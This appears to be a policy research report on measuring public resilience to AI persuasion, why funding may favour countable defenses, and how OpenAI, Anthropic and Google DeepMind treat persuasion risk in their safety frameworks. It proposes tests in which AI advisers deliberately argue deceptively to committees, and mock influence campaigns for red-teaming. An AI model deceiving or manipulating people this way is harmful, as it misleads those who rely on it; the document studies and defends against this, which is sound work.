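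The experts mapped how citizens, attackers, platforms, banks and government would affect one another in each of four scenarios, then added possible interventions to the maps. Seven areas came up in every scenario: local news, media literacy, proof of where content comes from, cybersecurity, management of AI risks, crisis protocols for platforms, and government preparedness. Seger (2026), in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*, says these promise to be the most efficient targets.

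The workshop was useful for finding weak points, especially those that appear only when several systems fail together, but it did not measure how strong any of the systems were. Nobody acted as a bank customer or a press officer under pressure, and the experts judged which interventions would help without observing any of them at work. A second workshop next year could produce different conclusions simply because different people attended, so comparing the two would not show whether Britain had become more resilient.

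Seger says that similar exercises anticipated communication failures during COVID-19 and events resembling the riots that followed a knife attack in Southport in 2024. According to a summary on the website The Living Library, the earlier workshops considered six scenarios, including a global health crisis, economic collapse and "xenophobic ethnic cleansing." With six scenarios this broad, later events were likely to resemble at least one. Seger's claim would be more convincing if the organizers had written down beforehand what would count as a correct prediction and had also reported their misses.

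Another kind of exercise comes closer to a stress test, which puts people or institutions under realistic pressure in a controlled setting and records how they perform. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, ran exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each one, 15 to 20 senior officials acted as cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a fictional, government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Unlike the Demos experts, the officials had to make decisions themselves. But the crisis was about computer security, and good decisions about a cyberattack might not carry over to a persuasion campaign. Running the Demos bank run scenario in this format would give a government a much better test of epistemic resilience.

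### Timing a correction

An exercise like that could also measure how quickly authorities respond to a false claim. Seger argues that a delay in official information after the Southport attack allowed rumors about the attacker to spread. Wilton Park, a British government agency that hosts policy discussions, similarly warns that adversaries can get their version of events out early and keep the government reacting to it.

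A small delay in correcting a rumor can matter a great deal when the rumor is spreading quickly. If 1,000 people have seen it and the number doubles every hour, 8,000 will have seen it after three hours and 64,000 after six.

A useful indicator would record when a false claim appeared, when an authority noticed it, when the authority published a correction, and when most of the people who had seen the claim had also seen the correction. If the authority kept its own records, it could start timing only when it noticed a claim and leave out the claims it missed. Outside testers could prevent this by planting false claims in a closed exercise and recording the times themselves.

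Exercises should also include some surprising true claims. Otherwise an authority could score very well by denying every rumor within minutes, and the first time it denied a true one in a real crisis, people would have good reason to stop listening. Exercises should therefore score accuracy as well as speed, much as discernment tests measure how well individuals tell true claims from false ones.

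Britain would first have to decide which institution's response it should time. Full Fact (2026), a fact-checking charity, says that several institutions share responsibility for elections, online safety and crisis communication, and that their roles are unclear or overlap. No single institution is responsible for keeping reliable information visible and trusted when it matters most. An exercise could still help, because it would reveal delays caused by agencies waiting for one another to speak.

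### Testing groups against a persuasive AI

Hackenburg and colleagues recorded what consenting adults thought and did after talking to a persuasive AI, but each participant talked to it alone. A group test could have committees answer questions with known answers under three conditions: without AI, with an AI that argues honestly for the right answer, and with an AI that argues deceptively for a wrong one. The invented figures below show what share of decisions three kinds of committee might get right.

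| Committee | No AI | Honest AI | Deceptive AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Dismissive | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Discerning | 60% | 75% | 55% |

A test with only a deceptive AI would rank the dismissive committee first, although that committee gains nothing from good advice. If honest and deceptive AI are equally common, the discerning committee does best, with 65% of its decisions correct, while the other two get 60%. But if four out of five AI advisers are honest, the trusting committee gets 72% and the discerning one 71%. The ranking depends on how often people expect to meet a deceptive AI, so the testers should publish all three results, not only an average.

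Such a test would be affordable if the effects were large. Researchers would need about 94 committees with the deceptive AI and 94 without AI to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40%. Participants would cost about £27,000 if each committee had 12 members working for an hour at the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid. Detecting the discerning committee's smaller fall, from 60% to 55%, would take about 1,530 committees in each condition and cost around £440,000. Better-defended groups are more expensive to test, though smaller committees or several decisions per committee would reduce the cost.

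Participants would have to agree to a test in which an AI might mislead them. That warning would probably put them on guard, so they would do better than people who met the same AI unexpectedly. Researchers could weaken this effect by not telling participants which condition they were in, and by surveying them again weeks later, when they were less alert.

### Which instruments come closest?

The table lists the response-time and committee tests as designs because the figures given for them above are hypothetical. The intervals are rough estimates of what would be practical, not commitments by the organizers.

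| Level | Instrument | What it captures | Possible interval | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | MIST | Telling real headlines from fake ones | A few months, with new headlines | Teach the headlines |
| Individuals | Truth Quest | Judging claims on a mock social media site | A year | Choose easy claims |
| Individuals | PISA 2029 | How 15-year-olds search and judge | About four years, if PISA keeps the subject | Teach to the test |
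| Platforms | Prevalence | Share of misleading posts on risky topics | Six months | Hide posts with the keywords, or turn lies into insinuation |
| Platforms | Misinformation premium | Engagement with low-credibility accounts | Six months | Change how the platform counts engagement |
| Institutions | Demos workshop | Experts' views of weak points | A year | Choose scenarios that suit existing plans |
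| Institutions | Officials' exercise | Decisions under simulated pressure | A year | Rehearse the scenario |
| Institutions | Response time | Speed, reach and accuracy of corrections | A few months | Deny every rumor, unless true claims are included |
| Groups | Committees facing an AI | Group decisions with honest and deceptive advice | Each major new model | Use a weak persuader |

The committee test and a timed exercise for officials would come closest to measuring collective resilience, because both would record what people did together while someone tried to mislead them. Among the tests with published results, the persuasion experiments are the best guide to how people respond to AI, and Truth Quest is the best for comparing countries. A foundation with a few hundred thousand pounds could adapt either the persuasion experiments or Truth Quest to check whether its training worked.

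Even together, these instruments don't cover people who talk to a chatbot for months and come to rely on it, or an AI that concentrates on a few officials. Science Feedback's six platforms also exclude private messaging services such as WhatsApp. There is also no obvious way to combine the results. A country might have skeptical citizens but slow authorities, and nobody knows how much faster the authorities would have to be to make up for a ten-point drop in the public's score.

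The most serious gap, as with the national indexes, is the lack of a comparison with real events. Seger describes a 2019 case that could have provided one, in which false WhatsApp rumors that Metro Bank was in trouble led customers to withdraw their money, although the bank was solvent. If researchers had tested people in several affected towns shortly beforehand, they could have checked whether customers in the higher-scoring towns withdrew less. They would also have had to interview some customers, because a person who knows that a rumor is false may still sensibly withdraw money if he expects his neighbors to believe it.

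## How could a measurement gap move money toward what can be counted?

Economists and psychologists have described four ways a measurement gap could draw money toward work with countable results. Funders may settle for a payoff they already know, employees may do what their employers reward, politicians may favor what voters can see, and reviewers who assess proposals one at a time may give little weight to whatever they find hard to judge.

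None of these explanations depends on the McNamara fallacy. But they come from research on genes, sales staff, floods and dinner plates, and some of its assumptions fit defenses against AI poorly.

### A known payoff can discourage exploration

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, a working paper by Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024, revised 2025), models people who choose among risky projects. Each project has a low, medium or high value. Everyone knows how common each value is, but nobody knows a particular project's value until someone tries it. In each of two rounds, people choose in turn, and at the end everyone learns the value of every project that anyone tried. Several people can choose the same project, and each gets its full value.

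Suppose there are five people and five projects. Each project is worth 0 with probability 0.5, 5 with probability 0.3, or 10 with probability 0.2, so an untried project is worth 3.5 on average. If nobody knows anything about any project, the five people each try a different one to learn the most. Each expects 3.5 in the first round. In the second round, everyone moves to the best project they found. The chance that at least one of the five is worth 10 is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), and the chance that the best is worth 5 is 30%, so each person expects about 8.2 in the second round and 11.7 over both rounds.

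Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one project is worth 5. Someone who tries an unknown project instead gives up 1.5 on average in the first round (5 − 3.5). She has a 20% chance of finding a project worth 10, which would add 5 to her second-round payoff, so her expected gain is 1. Since this is less than 1.5, everyone takes the known project in both rounds, earning 10 in total, and nobody finds a project worth 10.

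| What everyone learns at the start | Expected payoff per person | Chance that the group finds a project worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.7 | 67% |
| One project is worth 0 | 11.1 | 59% |
| One project is worth 5 | 10 | 0% |
| One project is worth 10 | 20 | 100% |

Accurate information makes everyone worse off here because each person leaves the exploring to others. If one person finds a project worth 10, all five can switch to it. Her exploring brings the group an expected gain of 5 (0.2 × 5 × 5), more than three times what she gives up to explore, but she receives only a fifth of that gain. A single funder who controlled all five choices would put one grantee on the known project and have the other four explore, for an expected total of 58.8 instead of 50.

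With these probabilities, learning the known project's value does harm only if that value is between about 4.4 and 6.2. Below that range someone would explore anyway, and above it the group does better with the known project than it would have by searching without information.

In December 2024 the researchers tested the model on 180 people, mostly students, who searched in groups of five for gems hidden in five mountains. Each mountain had a 60% chance of holding a topaz, a 20% chance of a ruby and a 20% chance of a diamond. In one version the gems were worth 1, 6 and 11, respectively. When the players learned at the start where a ruby was, the share of unknown mountains they explored fell by 39 percentage points. In rounds with at least one diamond, their chance of finding one fell by 56 percentage points. Learning the location of a topaz had no clear effect.

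The players who saw a ruby earned only about 5% less than those who saw nothing, because a ruby is a decent prize. Funders in the same position would get respectable results every year and might never notice that they had missed something better.

### Forty years of genetic research

Hoelzemann and colleagues also looked for the effect in research on genes that cause disease. In 1982 researchers found a moderate link between the gene APOA1 and Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of HDL cholesterol. Much of the later work followed that lead, and nobody identified the real cause, a different gene, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a disease of the colon, found only weak leads. Researchers then searched more widely and found the cause in 1991, eight years sooner, although the two diseases had a similar number of publications.

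To see whether this was typical, they used a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. They compared diseases for which the best gene found by 2000 had a medium score with those for which early work had found only low-scoring genes. The diseases with a medium-scoring gene were less likely to have a high-scoring one by 2019. The size of the difference is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. The introduction reports a difference of 16 percentage points and a delay of 2.8 years across 3,864 diseases, while the main table reports about 11 points and 1.7 years across 4,760 diseases.

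Some diseases with a medium-scoring gene may have no better gene to find, so the researchers who stayed with it would have lost nothing. To account for this, Hoelzemann and colleagues looked separately at diseases for which someone had found a high-scoring gene by 2019. The delay was still longer where the early lead had been a medium-scoring gene, which supports their explanation.

Their other check is weaker than it looks. Scientists tend to start with genes that humans share with mice, because experiments on mice are cheaper, so chance partly determines which diseases get a medium lead early. The researchers use this variation to estimate that a medium lead lowers the chance of a breakthrough by 60 percentage points. But the comparison group includes diseases for which scientists had already found a high-scoring gene by 2000. These count as breakthroughs from the start, which alone would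 produce a large difference.

### Does funding resilience reveal what it is worth?

In the model, anyone who tries a project learns exactly what it is worth. But a foundation that pays for a year of training against AI persuasion may learn very little about how the public would cope with a real campaign.

Suppose, in the same example, that trying a project reveals its value only with probability *q*. The explorer still gives up 1.5, but her expected gain falls from 1 to *q*, so she has even less reason to explore. The group's expected gain falls from 5 to 5*q*, so exploration still benefits the group if *q* is above 0.3. Below that, funders are right to stay with the project they know, and a better test would help them more than another resilience program. Poor measurement therefore makes exploration rarer, but it also reduces how much the group loses by not exploring.

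Funders don't know the payoff of chokepoint work either. If they treat the number of screened orders as the payoff, they may all settle on a project worth much less than 5. Hoelzemann and colleagues used only accurate information in their model, and they suggest the effect could be stronger if the data were imprecise or biased.

Diminishing returns would counter this shift toward what can be counted. Ten foundations that all pay for the same suppliers to screen the same orders don't each get the full benefit, whereas the players in the main experiment could all collect the same ruby. When the researchers paid only the first three players to choose a mountain, the fall in the chance of finding a diamond shrank from 56 points to 24, which was only marginally significant. When they paid only the first player, the fall disappeared. Foundations that find DNA screening already well funded may likewise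 fund something else.

The genetic data are less clear about this. A medium lead lowered the chance of a breakthrough by about 17 percentage points for diseases that few scientists studied. For diseases that many scientists studied, the estimate was 4 points, with a margin of error of about 30, so the effect there could have been just as large.

Even if this explanation were right about AI defenses, it would not establish measurability bias, which means favoring the easier-to-measure of two options with the same expected benefit. A funder who chooses a project worth 5 over one worth 3.5 on average is making the better choice for its own program. The loss is what other funders would have learned from the project it passed over.

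### Rewards for measured work can pull effort from the rest

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employee with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. Their main example is a plan to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to spend more time on the basic skills the test covers and less on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

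In the simplest version of the model, how tired the employee gets depends only on her total hours. She is willing to work up to some limit, say 40 hours a week, without extra pay, and doesn't mind how she divides those hours between the two tasks. An employer who pays a fixed salary can tell her how to divide them. But if the employer adds a bonus for the measured task, however small, she does best by spending every hour on it. If the unmeasured task is essential, the job then produces nothing of value, so the best bonus is zero, even when the bonus rests on a perfect measure.

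Suppose a grant officer works on both DNA screening and resilience to persuasion, and the value of her work equals the hours she spends on one multiplied by the hours she spends on the other. On a fixed salary, she spends 20 hours on each, and the value is 400. With a bonus for each thousand orders screened, she spends all 40 hours on screening, and the value falls to 0 even though the foundation reports its highest number of orders screened.

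Usually an extra hour on one task costs less than a full hour on the other, and neither task is completely essential. If the measure is accurate, the best reward for a unit of measured work is then

α = B₁ − s × B₂,

where B₁ is the value of another unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of another unit of unmeasured work, and *s* is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and *s* is 0.5, the employer should offer 6 instead of 10. If *s* is 1, the employer should offer only 2. And if doing more of the measured task makes the other one easier, *s* is negative and the reward should be more than 10. Holmstrom and Milgrom's full formula also weakens the reward when the measure is noisy and the employee dislikes risk.

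They recommend weaker rewards for measured work when it competes with valuable work that the employer can't measure. They also recommend grouping tasks into jobs by how easy they are to measure, so that one employee gets the measurable tasks and strong rewards for doing them well, while another gets the remaining tasks and a fixed salary. The employer could also limit the time an employee may spend on the better-rewarded activity.

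The evidence in their article is mostly about how companies pay people. At the time, franchisees who ran their own fast-food restaurants paid the chain at most 10% of sales and kept the rest. Managers of nearly identical chain-owned restaurants typically got no explicit reward for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that a manager with a strong sales bonus would neglect the restaurant's long-term value, whereas a franchisee owns that value and will look after it anyway. They also cite Anderson and Schmittlein, who found that makers of electronic components tended to employ their own sales staff where it was hard to measure what each person sold.

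Both patterns fit the model, but they show how employers write contracts, not how employees respond to them. The article's only direct example of a distorted response is an anecdote about a South Carolina teacher who gave her students answers to a state test in 1989 to improve her own rating. Her cheating is closer to Goodhart's law than to neglect of unmeasured work.

How far a measurement gap shifts spending on AI defenses depends largely on how foundations and ministries reward their staff. An officer on a fixed salary has no bonus to distort her choices, but promotions, praise and next year's budget could distort them too if they depend on figures. The employer in the model understands that the unmeasured work matters and sets rewards accordingly. A board that did the same would prevent the distortion, so the model predicts neglect of resilience only if the board ignores resilience or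 has to satisfy someone else who wants numbers.

The model also describes how one person divides attention between tasks, while most of the money for AI defenses goes to separate organizations. A bonus for screening more orders would not draw a DNA supplier away from teaching people to resist chatbots, because suppliers don't do that work. The effect is more plausible where the same people could do either job, as on a safety team at an AI company or in a small foundation. Giving the two areas to separate officers would protect the time spent on resilience, but it might not protect the budget for it, because only the officer for the countable area would have a figure to show when budgets are set.

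### Do voters reward what they can see?

Governments answer to voters, who know less than a foundation's board about what a program achieved. Mani and Mukand (2007), in *Democracy, visibility and public good provision*, ask how this affects the public services a government provides. They call a service less visible if voters can learn less from its results about how competent the government is. That can happen because the results are hard to observe, or because many other things affect them. Literacy, for example, is easy to measure, but it also depends on parents and teachers.

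In their model, the result of each service is the sum of the government's competence, the effort and money it puts in, and luck. Voters see only the results and use them to estimate competence, giving more weight to services in which luck matters less.

Suppose competence has a variance of 1 across possible governments, and luck adds a variance of 1 to the famine result and 4 to the malnutrition result. A one-unit improvement in the famine result then raises voters' estimate of the government's competence by 0.44, and the same improvement in the malnutrition result raises it by 0.11. A government that wants to be re-elected therefore gains four times as much from a unit of effort on famine as from one on malnutrition. This ratio would be the same if voters cared far more about malnutrition, because they use the results to judge the government's competence.

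Mani and Mukand think this helps explain why democratic India has prevented famines since independence but has done badly against everyday hunger, even though malnutrition kills far more people. They cite an estimate that 70 million people died in famines during the twentieth century, fewer than 100,000 of them in democracies.

Resilience to persuasion has low visibility for both of their reasons. But their model predicts that the gap between visible and less visible services first widens and then narrows as elections become more important to a government's survival. They note that highly democratic countries don't neglect health and education, which also have low visibility. The countries that pay for most AI defenses may therefore be past the point where the gap is widest.

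In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined data on disaster damage, federal spending and votes in US counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief, but on average they did not respond to spending on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in future damage. A 1% increase in preparedness spending was associated with a 0.11% to 0.13% fall in damage over the following election cycle. Damage averaged $16.5 billion a year and preparedness spending only $195 million, so even that small percentage fall was much larger in dollars than the spending increase. Yet the government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief, nearly 16 times as much as on preparedness.

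The study offers five possible reasons for the voters' behavior. People may prefer payments to themselves over projects that benefit everyone. They may not notice preparedness, partly because journalists cover dramatic rescues instead. They may not credit a president for benefits that arrive after he leaves office, and they can't see how bad a flood would have been without the levee. Or they may care little about the future. Only two of these reasons, that voters don't notice preparedness and can't see what it prevented, have much to do with measurement, and the study was not designed to determine how much each reason matters.

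A later study of American attitudes gives some support to the reasons that concern information. According to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), Bechtel and Mannino found that opponents of preparedness spending lacked information about its advantages over relief, or had misconceptions about them, but did not lack experience with disasters. If so, telling voters about the $15 might change some minds. Supporters of DNA screening could cite the rough British estimate of £3.50 gained for every £1 spent, but supporters of resilience to persuasion have no agreed figure.

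It is still doubtful that voters move money from resilience to chokepoints. Both are forms of preparedness, so Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that voters would reward neither. A typical voter has never heard how many DNA orders suppliers screened last year and is more likely to notice a media literacy course at her child's school, which would give politicians a reason to favor resilience. Voters can also see help after an attack, such as compensation for people whose bank accounts were emptied, so electoral pressure may take money from all kinds of prevention. It would favor chokepoints over resilience only if politicians needed to impress people who read program reports, such as auditors and legislative committees.

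Politicians also sometimes pay for preparedness without waiting for evidence that it works. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the federal government greatly increased its grants to fire departments, mostly to prepare for terrorism. With those grants included, preparedness spending rose from $1.75 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $3.55 in the three years before the 2004 election. Without them, it fell from $1.59 to $0.53. A frightening event seems to have redirected the money, and a major AI-run propaganda campaign could similarly direct money to resilience, even if no one could measure it.

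### What reviewers can't judge on its own

A reviewer can also undervalue a proposal without pressure from a board or voters. Hsee (1998) compared two sets of dinnerware. One had 24 intact pieces, and the other had the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw only the smaller set judged it more favorably than people who saw only the larger set judged theirs. When people saw both sets side by side, they preferred the larger one.

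This happens because some features are easier to judge in isolation than others. Anyone can see that broken plates are bad, but few people know whether 31 pieces is a lot for a dinnerware set until they see it next to a set of 24. In *The evaluability hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) had earlier tested this idea in four experiments with college students. He found that when one option is better on a feature that is easy to judge and the other is better on a feature that is hard to judge, people's preference can depend on whether they see the options separately or together. The feature that is hard to judge carries less weight when people see one option at a time.

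A later review by Hsee, Blount, Loewenstein and Bazerman (1999) describes similar reversals in a large number of studies. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* reports two experiments in which people preferred riskier gambles when they judged them separately and safer ones when they judged them together. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017), adding a third option changed the reversal, so results from experiments with two options may not predict how a reviewer judges thirty proposals.

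Many foundations consider proposals as they arrive. Suppose an officer reads that a training program raised people's discernment score, d′, to 1.20. She probably doesn't know whether that is good, so she may give it little weight and judge the proposal by its budget or the applicants' reputation. If she sees that score beside the 0.80 reached by the program in the earlier example, she can tell which program worked better.

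That comparison doesn't help her choose between resilience and DNA screening. A d′ of 1.20 and a million screened orders are on different scales, so she can't tell from them which defense reduces the risk more. Side-by-side comparison worked in the dinnerware experiments because both sets had pieces to count. Here, it may help only with the choice among resilience programs.

Another problem with applying this research to the measurement gap is that a feature can be easy to measure and still hard to judge. People neglected the number of plates even though it was exact. A million screened orders is also an exact number, but it means little by itself. Anyone can judge a story about a grandmother who hung up on an AI-run scam after taking a course, though it measures almost nothing. If an officer read a proposal with the figure one day and a proposal with the story another day, this effect might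 lead her to favor resilience. It would favor screening only if the screening company presented its count in a form that is easy to judge, such as "80% of the market."

A reversal also doesn't establish which preference is right. The answer is fairly clear for the dinnerware, since the owner of the larger set can throw the broken pieces away. But Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, points out that the experiments generally don't show whether either way of judging is reliable. Comparison can make a difference seem more important than it is. An officer who sees that one screening program covers 1.2 million orders and another covers a million may choose the larger one, even if its extra orders all come from universities that have never bought anything dangerous.

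### Would a better measure of resilience move the money?

All four explanations predict more money for chokepoints, at least under some conditions, so we can't tell them apart just by seeing that a budget favors chokepoints. Their predictions differ about who would be affected and what a new measure of resilience would change.

| Explanation | Whose choices it affects | When a new measure would attract money | What would count against it |
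|---|---|---|---|
| Funders settle for a known payoff | Many separate funders | If it shows that a resilience program beats the known alternative | One dominant funder, who would gain from its own exploring, avoids resilience too |
| Rewards favor measured work | Staff whose careers depend on results | If employers reward the new score | Staff with no reward for counts prefer them anyway |
| Voters reward visible results | Elected politicians | If voters hear about the score and believe it | Private foundations have the same preference |
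| Reviewers discount what they can't judge | Anyone who reviews proposals singly | If reviewers know what a good score is | The preference survives when proposals report the same measure side by side |

A new measure could also cause the problem that Hoelzemann and colleagues describe. Suppose a good trial showed that one online game gave people a modest but lasting improvement in discernment. Funders who had avoided resilience for lack of evidence could now pay for the game and report its results. This is like the point in the worked example when everyone learns that a project is worth 5. Funding for resilience would rise, but most of it might go to the game, and funders might stop trying untested approaches, such as exercises for officials or work with local news outlets, even if one of them would have done twice as much good.

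## Do AI developers leave persuasion out because it is hard to measure?

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they test for before releasing a model and what they will do if a model has them. A risk outside the framework may still get attention elsewhere in the company, but it is much less likely to delay a release. The frameworks are useful evidence about measurability bias because companies sometimes explain in them why they included or left out a risk.

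OpenAI's framework is the most informative. The company tracked persuasion for sixteen months, then stopped in the same revision that made "measurable" one of the conditions for tracking a risk. OpenAI gave a different reason for dropping persuasion and kept other risks that are at least as hard to measure, so difficulty of measurement may not be why it dropped persuasion.

### OpenAI used to test for it

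OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023, listed the risks it tracked and graded each from low to critical. OpenAI (2025) still included persuasion among them in February 2025, along with cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The critical level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

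OpenAI had ways to score persuasion at the time. One test compared a model's arguments with those people had written on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue against their opinions. In another, a model tried to talk a second model into giving it money.

OpenAI's recent models had reached the medium risk level by April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company had said it would not release any model above medium risk, so a rating one level higher would have been enough to block a release.

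### Five criteria

OpenAI replaced the framework on April 15, 2025. Under the new *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk meets five criteria, which were partly adapted from Meta's framework. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI didn't publish its assessment of persuasion against each criterion, so the last column below is a rough guess.

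| Criterion | What it requires | Would persuasion meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from the capability to severe harm | Probably, for example through an AI-driven bank run |
| Measurable | Evaluations that closely track the potential for severe harm | Probably not |
| Severe | A plausible threat that would cause severe harm | Only in extreme scenarios |
| Net new | Not achievable with the tools of about 2021 at the same scale or cost, or by the same people | Probably, for millions of private conversations at once |
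| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or that nobody can feasibly remedy | A bank run might, but a slow loss of trust might not |

To meet the measurability criterion, a persuasiveness score has to track the potential for severe harm. Experiments have shown that AI can be more persuasive than champion debaters, but nobody knows how many points of opinion change it would take to start a riot. Persuasion probably fails this criterion, so it is reasonable to read the new rules as leaving persuasion out because it is hard to measure.

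OpenAI did not give that explanation, though. The company wrote that the framework covers risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion." It added that many of the challenges need solutions at a systemic or societal level. It did not say which criterion persuasion failed. A risk has to meet all five, so either poor measurability or insufficient severity would have been enough to exclude persuasion. If OpenAI thought the harms were too small, a perfect measure would not have changed its decision.

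The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, rejected this reasoning and pointed to the old critical level, which described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Such a model could presumably persuade an official to start a war or an engineer to disable a power grid, so its harms would seem to be severe. OpenAI may have thought that no model would get near that level and that realistic influence operations do far less damage. That view would be defensible, but it concerns likelihood as much as severity, and the framework is supposed to cover dangers that don't exist yet.

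The definition of severe harm may favor what people can count, since it covers only deaths, grave injuries and financial losses. If a foreign power used AI to swing a national election, that would not qualify unless it led to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Measurability could therefore have influenced the decision even if OpenAI sincerely considered persuasion less severe. But the definition may have an innocent explanation, because almost anyone ranking disasters would start with the number of people killed.

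### Nuclear weapons stayed on the list

The 2025 framework has a second list, "research categories," for risks that don't meet the five criteria but that OpenAI thinks could cause or contribute to severe harm. Some are there because no one can measure them rigorously yet. OpenAI promises to develop better evaluations for them and to share what it finds where feasible. If persuasion's only problem had been measurement, it would have belonged on this list. Mowshowitz considered its absence from both lists a mistake.

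In the same revision, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the tracked list to the research list, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. OpenAI kept these weapons in the framework despite this severe measurement problem, but entirely removed persuasion, for which it already had tests.

OpenAI also accepts rough measures for some of the risks it tracks. A model reaches the high threshold for AI self-improvement when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024, which can't be easy to judge. The harm is also indirect, since the fear is that faster research would move too fast for the company to oversee. For chemical weapons, OpenAI uses its biological evaluations as indicators of the risk.

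These cases are the best evidence against the measurement explanation. OpenAI seems willing to accept a poor measure, or to wait for a better one, when it believes the harm would be severe enough.

One form of persuasion remained in the framework. The research category for long-range autonomy includes social engineering, which means tricking people into giving an attacker what he needs, such as a password. Keeping it fits the measurement explanation, because it is easy to tell whether the trick worked. It fits OpenAI's own explanation equally well, because the persuasion here is one step in a cyberattack, which can more easily cause harm on the scale the framework requires.

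### Was persuasion about to become inconvenient?

Critics suggested less flattering reasons. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that fights AI-manipulated content, told Goldman and Kahn that one had to wonder whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues." Miranda Bogen of the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems were approaching it.

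Bogen's concern is worth taking seriously, because persuasion was one step below the level that would have blocked a release. But the revision that took persuasion off the list also removed that limit. The new rules let OpenAI release a model with a high capability if the safeguards were sufficient, so OpenAI could have kept persuasion on the list without having to withhold the model.

OpenAI also kept cybersecurity among the risks it tracks, and that later disrupted its own training. In August 2026 it found that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity. It paused about two weeks of training and left its largest planned training run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). If OpenAI removed every risk that was inconvenient to it, it would presumably have removed cybersecurity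 too.

However, safeguards against persuasion might have cost OpenAI more revenue than safeguards against pathogens, because far more customers want help with advertisements, speeches and fundraising letters than with pathogens. If OpenAI had rated a model high on persuasion, it would have had to limit some of the model's most ordinary uses or explain why it hadn't. No public evidence shows that this influenced the decision, but it is a more specific commercial motive than a general wish for revenue.

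Courtney Radsch, who studies AI ethics, objected instead that the decision ignored context, because persuasion may be especially dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. A threshold based on total deaths or damage would miss many of these harms, even if they were devastating for the people affected.

The most direct support for the measurement explanation came from an AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn. He said that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before a model's release and is more amorphous and ambivalent than the risk of a chemical, biological or cyber attack. He thought it reasonable for OpenAI to rely on its terms of service instead. But he did not work for OpenAI, so although his comments are evidence that persuasion is hard to evaluate, they are not evidence that this difficulty motivated the company.

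His word "ambivalent" refers to a real problem. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with a chatbot could lead people to question conspiracy theories, and a test that recorded only how much the chatbot changed their beliefs would count this as dangerous. The capabilities OpenAI tracks can also do good, as the company emphasizes, but with biology it can at least ask whether a model helps with a particular step toward a weapon.

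### Rules and monitoring in place of a test

OpenAI kept working on persuasion after it stopped testing for it under the framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns the problem to the Model Spec (OpenAI's public guidelines for how models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The company also supports C2PA, a group that develops a technical standard for recording where media came from.

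Through monitoring, OpenAI's investigators can see how people use a model in a real influence operation, which a pre-release experiment with paid volunteers can only imitate. But the investigators can act only once the operation has begun, and they can't see what someone does with a model running on his own computer.

The influence operations that OpenAI shuts down, like seizures of smuggled chips, are easy to count, but the count is hard to interpret. To measure how well it detects these operations, the company could pay outside testers to prepare mock campaigns through ordinary accounts, without publishing the material, and then report what share its investigators caught. Test orders measure DNA screening in much the same way.

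The Model Spec is harder to turn into a measure. OpenAI reorganized it in October 2026 around five values, including human agency, and models should now help users make their own decisions. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that, by OpenAI's account, current models don't fully reflect the new version. Human agency mainly protects the person using the model. It gives less guidance for handling a user who asks for a thousand polite messages to send to other people.

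Provenance records have a narrower use. They can show that an AI made a photograph, but they can't show whether an argument is misleading.

### What other companies decided

OpenAI had been unusual in tracking persuasion. Mowshowitz noted that similar frameworks at other companies left it out, so an explanation of the omission that applies only to OpenAI would be incomplete.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 is closer to the measurement explanation than anything OpenAI wrote. In it, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but said that this capability was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments. Anthropic could already measure persuasion in a limited way. Six months earlier, it had published an experiment in which arguments by its best model changed people's minds about as much as arguments by human writers. It presumably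 lacked a way to decide what score should lead it to hold back a model. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so the 2024 wording shows only its reasons at the time.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, and severe harm would likely result. The company has since published evaluations of its models for this risk.

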